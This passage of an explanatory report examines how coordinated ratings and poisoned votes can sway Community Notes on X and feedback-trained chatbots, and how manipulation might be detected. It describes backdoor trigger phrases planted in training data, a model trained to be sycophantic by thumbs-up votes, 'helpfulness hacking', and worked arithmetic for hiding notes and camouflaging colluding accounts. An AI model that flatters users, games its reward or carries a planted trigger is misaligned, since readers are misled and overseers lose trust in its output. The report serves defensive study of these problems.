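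Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that a few dishonest votes can change a chatbot's answer because most other feedback is about something else. If 10,000 people vote on recipes and cover letters, their votes have little effect on the model's answer about the S&P 500, so they do little to counter 100 poisoned votes that all shift that answer in the same direction. Ratings on a note are all about the same text, so 10,000 honest ratings would easily outweigh 100 dishonest ones. The hypothesis fits their results well.

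Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern at an earlier stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to cause this behavior, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

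The researchers saw something similar when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a secret phrase was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. A company therefore can't count on a larger model or more data to dilute an attack, at least at the sizes the researchers tested.

PoisonBench is compatible with this. Fu and colleagues found that an attack's effect depends on the share of poisoned data, but they altered part of an existing dataset, so a larger share also meant a larger number of poisoned examples. Finding out which one matters requires experiments that change the two separately, as Hillel's and Souly's did.

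The comparison with Souly and colleagues has limits. Their attackers wrote the training examples and used a secret phrase that never appears in ordinary text, so no clean example could teach the model to respond to it normally. An attacker who wants to change the answer about polling places doesn't have this advantage, because honest people also ask about polling places and vote on the answers. The result from Hillel and colleagues probably applies best to obscure or very new claims, which few other people have asked about. A fact-checker also has the fewest other sources for those claims.

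Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their attacks. They did not test whether the effects of poisoned web text would last through all the later training that a commercial model goes through.

If a hundred votes are enough, an attacker hardly needs a group. One person could cast them in a few days, or twenty people could cast five each. A group would be more useful if the company filtered votes or limited how much each account could contribute.

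### An unwanted change without an attacker

Hillel and colleagues could not test whether votes carry enough weight to change a model in public use, but an episode at OpenAI in 2025 suggests that they do. In late April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable, a tendency called sycophancy.

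OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

A fact-checker that tends to agree with its users has a serious fault. Someone who wrongly believes that the city closed half of its polling places may well upvote an answer that confirms this and downvote one that corrects it. If enough people vote this way, the model learns to confirm what users already believe, even if the votes are sincere and uncoordinated.

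The episode is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed. Many users also shared a preference for agreement, whereas a small group with an unusual goal would have to influence the model despite everyone else's votes. And the model became too agreeable in general, which is different from learning a particular false claim.

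### Who writes the notes on X?

In Community Notes, user ratings decide whether a note appears and also influence the AI programs that write later notes. According to the R Street Institute, these programs wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and 18.0% of their notes became visible to the public, compared with 8.9% of notes by people.

DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two journalists from Indicator, reported that X itself runs the six accounts behind the Community Writer. In September, those accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes that X displayed. Indicator had reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of that month, but it wrongly attributed this growing power over the programme to a tiny group of "hobbyists and researchers".

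The notes from X's Community Writer don't seem unusually good. When DiResta and her co-authors included the notes it had deleted, its overall success rate was about 9%, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers. The Community Writer's advantage is scale. It drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which around 3,600 were displayed. An independent developer would have to pay for a comparable amount of AI use.

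People still decide which of these notes appear, and they do catch mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted.

The ratings also steer the writers in several ways. The most direct is a limit on how many notes each AI account may submit. Miller and colleagues explain that this depends mainly on the account's "hit rate" over the previous two weeks:

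hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes that count

Notes without a verdict count only if they have at least ten ratings. An account with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Accounts with a hit rate below 5% also lose access to the larger feeds of posts to write about. The largest feed has 57 times as many posts as the smallest.

Past ratings also train the software that the writers use. ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on ratings and the reasons raters ticked, predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. X uses it to help decide which AI accounts may start publishing notes, and the Community Writer uses it to choose between drafts. Another model estimates which posts will probably get a visible note, so the Community Writer can deal with those first.

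The Community Writer also uses a custom version of Grok. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed a training method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the system would use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected helpfulness score. Training would then make drafts with high expected scores more likely. Miller and colleagues describe the custom Grok's training only in general terms, as a way to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation, so X may be using a simpler method.

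### How bad ratings could affect later notes

None of the studies discussed so far shows manipulated ratings changing what an AI note writer produces. Hillel and colleagues trained general chatbots, rather than note writers, on manipulated votes. Selvam and colleagues and Truong and colleagues manipulated notes' scores but did not train a writer on the results. The following account of how these two kinds of manipulation could combine is inferred from what X has published, and no one in these studies observed it.

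Submission limits would be the simplest target. Suppose an independent AI writer has 1,000 notes that count over two weeks, with 200 on display and none rejected. Its hit rate is 20%, so it may submit 500 notes a day. If a coordinated group gets 100 of the displayed notes hidden, the hit rate drops to 10% and the limit to 50 a day, fewer than the writer had been submitting. If each note were as easy to remove as the accurate one about polling places, hiding those 100 would take 800 hostile ratings. X has special rules for sudden drops in quality, so the actual limit might be different.

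Attacking X's own accounts this way would be much harder. They had about 3,600 notes on display from four weeks in June, so a group would have to keep hiding around 900 every two weeks to halve their success. A campaign on that scale would probably attract attention. Independent writers are easier targets, and losing them would leave the programme even more dependent on X.

An attacker who wanted to protect one politician might do better to target the model that predicts which posts will get a visible note. According to Miller and colleagues, this model uses the outcomes of earlier notes on the same author's posts. The five accounts that voted down notes on Rishi Sunak's posts in 2024 could only affect existing notes. In the current system, a similar campaign might also train the model to predict that notes on a politician's posts will usually fail. The Community Writer would then give those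 posts lower priority, and some corrections might never get written.

This would be hard to spot, because a note that doesn't exist can't receive hostile ratings. Human writers could supply some of the missing notes, but in June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI.

Sincere disagreement could have the same effect. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes her AI note writer, which corrects election rumours and submits nothing without her approval. She found that even an accurate, neutrally worded note might not persuade the raters. If notes about election fraud keep failing because the two sides disagree, a system that learns from those failures may write fewer such notes, even if nobody has organised the opposition.

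Getting an AI writer to produce false notes looks harder than getting it not to write notes. Under the proposed training scheme, the reward is a helpfulness score, so votes from only one side would have much less influence than they do on a chatbot trained on simple counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The group would have to fake consensus on many notes. At the 4% success rate that Laprevotte estimated for five accounts, it would have to target about 2,500 notes to get 100 false ones into the training data. Those 100 notes would also have to make similar claims to teach the model anything as specific as the false financial news.

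The Community Writer also looks for evidence before it writes, so it depends less on what it remembers than the models that Hillel and colleagues tested did. Checking the city's list might correct a false belief about polling places. But a bad habit from training could remain, such as being too willing to trust a certain kind of source or to treat a certain kind of claim as mere opinion. The result on insecure code suggests that such habits are easier to change through votes.

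Attackers might also influence what the Community Writer drafts by suggesting sources when they request a note. A group could promote a misleading source and then approve the resulting note, much as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* first gets the false answer and then rewards it. Unlike the model in that experiment, which had been told to repeat the claim, the Community Writer can look at other evidence and discard a weak draft.

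Finally, AI writers could learn to mislead raters without help from attackers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to get high scores becomes very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong. This is the counterpart of sycophancy in a system that rewards broad agreement. Flattering one side would not earn a high score because the other side would object, but a mistake that neither side notices would not lower the score.

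## What happens when opposing groups push at the same time?

In most of the examples so far, one group manipulates the feedback while everyone else rates honestly. During an election, both sides have a reason to manipulate it. Whether their efforts cancel out depends largely on how the system combines the ratings.

### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose a website asks users to rate a claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and publishes the mean. Fifty people sincerely rate the claim 0.8 and fifty others sincerely rate it 0.4, so the site publishes 0.6. If the first group reports 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.7, which is closer to what its members believe. If the second group then responds by reporting 0, the mean falls to 0.5.

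| | Second group reports 0.4 (honest) | Second group reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First group reports 0.8 (honest) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First group reports 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each group gets a result closer to its own view by exaggerating, whatever the other group does. The two exaggerations partly cancel, since 0.5 is not far from the honest 0.6, but the result no longer reflects what either group thinks. It would still be 0.5 if the first group were completely certain the claim was true. With seventy people in the first group and thirty in the second, it would be 0.7. Once both sides exaggerate, the mean depends only on how many accounts each side has, and it favors the larger side.

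Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 3.0% of ratings on Community Notes are "somewhat helpful", the middle option. Most raters may simply have clear opinions, so this doesn't show that they exaggerate. But someone who finds a note mediocre and wants it hidden has a reason to choose "not helpful", because matrix factorization treats the ratings on each side much like an average.

### Medians reward extra accounts

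A median removes the reason to exaggerate. It is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. An odd number of raters makes this easiest to follow, so suppose one more person rates the claim 0.6, making 101. The median is then 0.6, and it stays there even if the first group reports 1.0 and the second reports 0, because there are still fifty ratings above it and fifty below. A member of the first group can move the median only by reporting less than 0.6, which would pull the result further from their own view.

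This works as long as each person prefers results closer to their own view. Someone who wants to discredit the website may prefer any wrong verdict to a right one. If the person in the middle feels that way, they can report 1.0 and move the median to 0.8.

A median removes the reason to misstate an opinion, but it doesn't protect against extra accounts. If a member of the first group adds two accounts that both report 1.0, there are 103 ratings and the middle one is 0.8. The same two accounts would have raised the mean by less than 0.01. The median is easy to move here because almost nobody holds a view near the middle, as is common on divisive subjects. The second group could respond with four accounts of its own and bring the median down to 0.4, so people in both groups have a reason to create extra accounts.

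### Under bridging, a big enough fight hides the note

Community Notes uses neither of these rules, and opposing pushes affect it differently. In the earlier example, the accurate note about polling places had twenty raters on each side and 65% approval from both. Eight hostile ratings at −0.5 would be enough to hide it. The table uses the same simplified arithmetic as before to show what happens if a group of the same size at +0.5 responds by rating the note helpful.

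| Ratings added by each group | "Helpful" at +0.5 | "Helpful" at −0.5 | Helpfulness score | Viewpoint score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.48 | 0 | Shown |
| 8 | 21 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 0.44 | 0.29 | Shown |
| 21 | 34 of 41 | 13 of 41 | 0.40 | 0.51 | Hidden |
| 100 | 113 of 120 | 13 of 120 | 0.36 | 0.83 | Hidden |

When each group adds eight ratings, the supporters save the note. When each adds 21, the note just passes the helpfulness threshold, but the two sides are so far apart that it fails the viewpoint test. More supporters at +0.5 would only widen the gap. A campaign to defend an accurate note can therefore help keep it from being shown if all the defenders come from the same side.

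This deadlock favors the group that wanted no correction, because none appears. It can happen without deliberate suppression, since two groups of sincere people who disagree strongly enough will produce the same ratings.

### Election notes in four countries

The best evidence of how often this happens comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who analysed the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025. They first tested whether the algorithm's line of disagreement matches real politics outside the United States, where Twitter developed the algorithm. To do this, they placed X accounts on a political map based on which members of parliament each one follows.

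In all 13 countries examined, the line matched the main political divide fairly well. When two posts had notes on opposite sides of the line, the political positions of the people who wrote the posts correctly predicted which note was on which side about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts were on the other. In Japan and Brazil, the line also partly reflected how people feel about elites.

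This helps the algorithm, which is supposed to identify who usually disagrees, but it also makes notes on politically divisive subjects harder to publish. To measure how much harder, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared election notes with all notes from the same period, from a month before each election to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|
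| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the figure was 39%. Few people side with scammers, so there is little to disagree about.

The gap was widest in the United States but appeared in all four elections, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Disagreement probably explains much of it, but the comparison can't show how much. Election notes might be worse on average or contain more opinion, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the hidden ones were accurate. Some notes may also have been hidden because they had too few ratings, not because raters disagreed.

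Results for individual accounts are more extreme. Among posts on which someone had proposed a note, about 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account received a visible one. Both figures are probably somewhat too low, because they leave out deleted posts, and authors are more likely to delete a post after a note appears on it. The Federalist blamed organised downvoting for the near absence of visible notes on the campaign's posts, but ordinary disagreement about a very divisive account could explain most of it.

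Citing professional fact-checkers may help resolve some deadlocks. American notes that did so succeeded 21.3% of the time, well above average. Among these notes, the rate was 26.9% for writers the algorithm placed on the right and 17.6% for those it placed on the left. Perhaps a fact-check is more persuasive when it comes from someone whose side tends to distrust fact-checkers, although these writers may also have picked easier cases.

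### Zero votes out of 24,000

Disagreement can block a correction even when the facts are easy to check. DiResta examined a false claim of election fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts on X said that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count and that none went to Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate.

The Associated Press's automatic results feed had caused the confusion. It updated the totals for some candidates, including the incumbent mayor Karen Bass, sixty seconds before it added Pratt's votes, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes and Bass received 12,850. The county's records were public, and the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who works for the Trump administration, said the claim was false.

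DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and X displayed none of them. NoteTracker, a university dashboard, classified nearly all of them as lacking consensus among raters rather than lacking enough ratings.

She attributes this to people who already believed the election was rigged and wouldn't approve any correction, however good its sources. She also mentions a less political explanation. People tend to rate notes on posts they come across, so the raters of a post that circulates mostly on one side may not be diverse enough. She doubts this was the main problem, given how many people saw the posts. Her data covered the notes and their status over time. The individual ratings, which X also publishes, could show whether the opposition came mostly from one side and whether the same accounts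 kept appearing together.

### What the midterms add

Four months later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reviewed posts spreading 27 false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. It found that 93.1% of the posts had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the claims had no notes. Musk's account spread at least four false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

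The 93.1% figure measures how little protection readers had, not how often raters deadlocked. A post without a visible note might have had fifty proposed notes that raters disagreed about, one note that nobody rated, or no proposed note at all.

An earlier count comes closer to measuring deadlock. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election and found that 209 (74%) had accurate notes that X did not display. The group is one of X's most vocal critics, and X has sued it, so it was not a neutral judge. The two percentages come from different samples, so they don't show that the system got worse between the elections.

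None of this proves manipulation, since all of these counts show which notes appeared and not what kept the others hidden.

Political disagreement doesn't always keep notes from being published. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) is based on 6,519 notes that a journalist at Indicator collected, all of which Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics. Some of these corrected politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Meta doesn't publish the notes that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether political notes succeed less often on its platforms, as they do on X.

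### Is silence better than a partisan verdict?

The bridging rule may be better than the alternatives. If a simple majority decided, the side with more raters could put its own version of events under its opponents' posts, with the platform's label on it. People who saw a few notes like that would have good reason to ignore the rest. Showing no note leaves a false post uncorrected, but it doesn't add another false claim.

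The Los Angeles case also supports this argument. Eight of the 60 notes said the false claim was true, and the rule kept those hidden as well. It also blocked an early draft from X's own AI tool. That draft confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but did not identify the claim itself as wrong.

X defends the system by pointing to the notes that do appear. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, says in Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* that notes are so effective "because of their quality". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research in which people trusted notes more than warnings from expert fact-checkers. Despite her criticism, DiResta supports Community Notes as an addition to professional fact-checking. She points out that when Twitter itself labelled false election claims in 2020, many people dismissed the fact-checkers as biased.

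This defence is strong when the facts are unclear or the argument is about values. If two groups disagree about whether moving a polling place five miles away amounts to closing it, a platform probably shouldn't side with either. The defence is much weaker when public records settle the matter, as they did in Los Angeles. The algorithm uses only ratings, so it treats both kinds of disagreement alike.

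Readers can't tell them apart either. Someone who saw the claim about Pratt saw no correction, just as if nobody had objected to it. The lack of a correction is therefore less neutral than it looks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observe that X chooses how much of this silence to accept when it sets the viewpoint threshold and the penalties in the model.

### When opposing groups train the same model

Opposing groups can deadlock on Community Notes because the system can leave a note hidden. A chatbot normally has to answer, so opposing votes on its answers must affect it in some other way. Research on this mostly concerns "algorithmic collective action", in which people coordinate changes to their own data to steer a company's model. This isn't always hostile, since freelancers might do it to get fairer treatment from a platform that ranks them.

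The basic theory comes from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. One group controls a small share of the training examples. It adds a signal to them, such as an unusual character, and gives them all the label it wants. It succeeds when the trained model gives that label to any new example containing the signal. For a model that has learned its data perfectly, the theory guarantees that

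success rate ≥ 1 − (everyone else's share / group's share) × natural frequency × resistance

Natural frequency is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. Resistance measures how strongly those examples favour a different label, and is at most 1. Suppose the group supplies 0.5% of the data, its signal occurs naturally in one example in 10,000, and resistance is 1. The group then succeeds at least 98% of the time (1 − 199 × 0.0001). If the signal instead occurs in one example in 100, the formula gives no guarantee of success.

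Hardt and colleagues tested this on about 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a small language model that predicts each person's skills. A group that inserted a rare dash every twenty words and changed the label could control the prediction by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When the group could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, and even then it couldn't reliably control the model's top prediction.

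The theory assumes that the company trains on the data as it arrives, that every member follows the plan and that there is only one group. But the formula also gives a rough idea of what would happen if a rival group of the same size used the same signal with the opposite label. The signal would no longer be rare and the guarantee would fall to zero, so neither group could count on winning.

### Groups that collide by accident

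Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of competition directly in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*. In a similar résumé experiment, two groups each inserted a character to get the label they wanted. When both used the same character for different labels, both lost some influence.

More surprisingly, two groups could ruin each other's efforts even when they used different characters and pursued different labels. In one case, groups that each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded nearly 25% of the time together. The model had never seen either character, and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units, treated the two as identical. One group needed almost twice as many members as the other to succeed. This conflict disappeared with more ordinary characters, and when participation was low, a second group could even help the first.

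Karan and colleagues also ran an experiment on film ratings with matrix factorization, the technique behind Community Notes. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 people changed their ratings of ten films to the highest or lowest score, and the researchers measured how often those films reached other users' top-ten lists.

| What the two groups wanted | Effect on each other |
|---|---|
| Both promoted films | Helped |
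| Both demoted films | Helped |
| One promoted films, the other demoted films | Both did worse |

The promoters and demoters hindered each other even though the researchers had chosen groups with very different tastes. A group's size mattered much more than how similar its members were. Demoting a film seemed easier than promoting one, probably because there are far more than ten films and a small drop can push one off the top-ten list. The comparison with Community Notes is limited, because hiding a note is easier than publishing one for a different reason and the film system has no rule requiring agreement between opponents.

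Later theory covers more general cases. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the groups' sizes and the overlap between their goals affect what a classifier learns. A follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), gives bounds on success that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups. The bounds held in tests on artificial data and American census data.

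The bigger group doesn't always have the advantage. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that a group with 0.25% of the data and 10% noise (members who don't follow the plan exactly) outperformed one with 0.5% of the data and 40% noise. A few dozen disciplined operators might beat a larger crowd of volunteers. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. This fits the finding that a hundred poisoned votes could survive among ten thousand ordinary ones.

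### Can training reward honest feedback?

If a median can remove the reason to exaggerate about a single claim, something similar might work for preference training. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The goal in their analysis is a model that maximizes raters' average satisfaction.

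Existing methods designed for raters with different preferences are provably not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. One example is a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates how much they care about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to the others. The exaggeration has a large effect because no other rater's feedback counters it.

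Complete protection can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, in some cases any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two options fixed in advance. Both kinds of rule can leave almost everyone unhappy.

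Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the answers, and picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Raters gain less from lying as each gives more feedback, and with enough raters and feedback, the result approaches the best possible one.

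These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. Each rater must also judge a varied enough set of answers. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down twice a year gives too little feedback to estimate their preferences. The method also treats each rater as one person, so controlled accounts would distort its medians as in the example with 101 raters.

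The experiments on competing groups used résumés, film ratings, census data, and artificial data, so it isn't clear how well their results apply to fact-checking. To test this directly, researchers could have two groups vote on a chatbot's answers to the same disputed claims, then train the model on all the votes and compare its answers with those of a model trained only on honest votes.

A study of opposing groups should include cases where they target different claims. If one group upvotes a false answer about polling places and another downvotes it, their votes would probably partly offset each other. But if the first group concentrates on polling places and the second on vote counts, their votes wouldn't offset each other, and the model could learn both falsehoods.

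## How can manipulated feedback be detected?

Opposing campaigns don't reliably cancel each other out, so an operator who wants trustworthy feedback has to identify which feedback is manipulated. Ratings don't show why users gave them, so most detection methods look for accounts that repeatedly act together or are repeatedly wrong, though a careful attacker can avoid both patterns.

### Accounts that keep rating the same notes

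If two strangers each rate 100 notes picked at random from 10,000, they will have one note in common on average (100 × 100 / 10,000). If a marketing firm uses the same twelve accounts to rate thirty target notes, every pair of those accounts will have at least thirty notes in common, which would almost never happen by chance between strangers.

If a group manipulated only one note, each pair of accounts would have just that one suspicious note in common, which could easily be a coincidence. Selvam and colleagues point out that reusing the accounts exposes them, because the pattern becomes clearer with every note the group manipulates.

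The firm can hide the pattern by buying more accounts. If it has 120 and picks twelve at random for each of the thirty targets, any two accounts share only about 0.3 targets on average. Having ten times as many accounts reduces the overlap about a hundredfold.

X looks for correlated raters in several ways, including a method it calls "post selection similarity". In May 2025 it extended these checks to coordination between people who write notes and people who rate them, according to BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). X said that when its algorithm finds abnormal correlations, the system automatically stops those ratings from helping a note become "helpful".

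Social Media Today describes the effect differently, reporting that X treats coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user, which would leave the group with one vote instead of none. X's statement mentions only notes that become helpful, not notes that a group is trying to hide. But Selvam and colleagues also describe rescoring notes without the suspicious ratings and looking for large changes, which could in principle expose suppression too.

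Honest users can also be flagged for matching ratings. Followers of one politician see the same posts and tend to rate the notes on them alike. Suppose 1,000 followers have rated the same thirty notes, and any two of them agree on each note 90% of the time. The chance that a particular pair agrees on all thirty is about 4% (0.9³⁰). But 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, so about 21,000 pairs would match perfectly without any coordination.

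A detector also has to allow for how many notes people could choose from. *A Deep Dive Into X's Community Notes Report*, by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, counted 1.12 million notes in English and 165,000 in Spanish up to March 2025. All else being equal, two people who rate only Spanish notes would by chance rate nearly seven times as many of the same notes as two people who rate only English ones. An overlap threshold that works for English could therefore flag honest Spanish speakers.

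Real ratings are just as ambiguous. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, raters who resembled a note's writer became more favourable after publication, whether the note cited left-leaning, right-leaning or unbiased websites. According to the study, the split between them and other raters could be a healthy check on poor notes, or it could come from coordination or ideology.

Finding the group is hard because a thousand raters can form more than 10²³ different groups of ten. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) studies this problem among academics who review each other's papers. Its method clusters reviewers by research interests and institution, then measures how far each cluster's scores are from those expected. Finally, it removes uninvolved reviewers from the most suspicious clusters until a core group remains.

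Clustering raters to detect collusion relies on the colluders having something in common. Colleagues at one university usually do, but a group that fabricates consensus on Community Notes deliberately gives its accounts different rating histories. A method that clustered raters by viewpoint would probably put these accounts in separate clusters and miss the connection between them.

### Accounts that are often wrong

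Another approach estimates how often each rater is right, without considering who acts together. The Dawid–Skene method can do this without knowing the correct answers in advance. It typically starts by treating the majority's answer on each item as correct and uses those answers to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then gives accurate raters more weight, works out the answers again, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing.

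If p is the probability that a rater is right, the rater's weight is the "log-odds" of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| How often the rater is right | Weight | Effect of the rater's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +1.39 | Counts in favour of the rater's answer |
| 60% | +0.41 | Counts slightly in favour |
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 20% | −1.39 | Counts against the rater's answer |

One rater who is right 80% of the time outweighs three who are right 60% of the time. Someone who is right only 20% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 80% of the time, because the system can reverse their answers. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this way of weighting raters is the best possible if raters err independently and their true accuracy is known. In practice, the system has to estimate their accuracy.

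Whether weighting helps depends on how the bad raters behave. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid–Skene method with a majority vote in two situations. When most raters are spammers, the experts have little influence on a majority vote, but the Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts. When raters are experts on only one type of item, the Dawid–Skene method does worse than a majority vote because it also gives their answers extra weight on items they know nothing about.

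An attacker can exploit this misplaced trust by rating most items accurately and lying about the one that matters, a tactic called camouflage. Suppose an account rates 100 notes, getting 95 of the 99 ordinary ones right and lying about the polling-place note. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so its weight is 2.94. Twelve such accounts have a combined weight of 35.3, enough to outvote 25 honest raters who are right 80% of the time. In a simple majority vote, they could outvote only eleven.

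Weighting by reliability has therefore more than doubled the group's power. If the group wins, the method also treats the group's lie as correct, and each account's measured accuracy rises to 96%. X's reputation filter is cruder because it either keeps or removes a rater, but it has the same circular problem when bad raters help decide the results used to check them.

### Why a few trusted answers help so much

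Better mathematics alone can't solve the circularity. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why, using a system in which fewer than half the raters are reliable. The dishonest raters can form a group that is as large and consistent as the honest one but favours different items. Only information from outside the ratings can then show which group is honest.

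One solution is for the operator to rate a few items personally. Reliable raters should broadly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The operator compares each cluster's ratings with their own and keeps the cluster that matches best.

The method looks for a simple pattern across the whole table of ratings, as matrix factorization does, because two raters may have no items in common to compare. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that neither the operator nor each rater has to do more work as the system grows, if the number of items grows in proportion to the number of raters. Halving the acceptable error takes roughly four times as many trusted ratings and, under their guarantee, sixteen times as many ratings from each rater, though they suspect that the second figure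 could be lower.

The proof holds even if dishonest raters collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. But it assumes that the operator assigns items at random and that reliable raters make independent errors. Community Notes lets people choose what to rate, and sincere partisans tend to make the same errors. On a divisive subject, honest raters might also form two clusters, one for each side. Keeping only the better cluster would remove one side of the disagreement that a bridging algorithm needs.

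*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents a more practical way to use trusted answers. Facebook had just introduced a tool in Germany for reporting false news, and experts could check only a few of the stories that users flagged. The paper's algorithm, Detective, chooses which stories to send to the experts. It estimates how likely each story is to be false, multiplies this by the number of people who have yet to see it, and picks the stories with the highest results.

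Each expert verdict also shows which users were right about that story. For every user, Detective estimates how often they flag false stories and how often they leave true ones unflagged. A single verdict can therefore update the estimates for everyone who saw the story.

Detective draws a plausible value for a user's accuracy at random instead of always using its best estimate, so it sometimes relies on someone with a short record. Otherwise, it might keep relying on a familiar user who is slightly better than chance and never detect that a newcomer is always right. Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that an algorithm using only fixed estimates can keep making this mistake indefinitely.

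A simulation tested Detective on a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people. In each of 100 rounds, users posted 25 stories, about a fifth of them false, and experts checked five. Good users were right 90% of the time, indifferent users 50%, and spammers 10%. Detective performed almost as well as an ideal system that knew which stories were false. In a test with only good users and spammers, Detective still worked when spammers were the majority, while a version that trusted everyone equally got worse.

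The simulated spammers made detection fairly easy. They never behaved well to build up trust, and a user who is wrong 90% of the time is very informative once the system has noticed. Detective also treats a story as less likely to be false when reliable users see it and don't flag it. A camouflaged group could exploit this by correctly flagging ordinary false stories but not the one it wants to protect, which might then never reach the experts.

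Trusted answers would be more effective against camouflage if experts checked the disputed item itself. If an expert found that twelve accounts with excellent records were all wrong about the polling-place note, that would be worth investigating, because the chance that twelve independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong is about four in a billion. But twelve sincere partisans could easily all be wrong together, because their errors aren't independent.

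By 2018, Facebook was using professional fact-checkers' verdicts to score its users. Community Notes has no comparable set of verdicts to score its users against. Adding one would give someone the authority to decide what is true, which the system was supposed to avoid.

### Lessons from trolls

The same ideas apply to the feedback that trains chatbots. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a model that learns from users to tell safe messages from abusive ones. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten from each user. Half of the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

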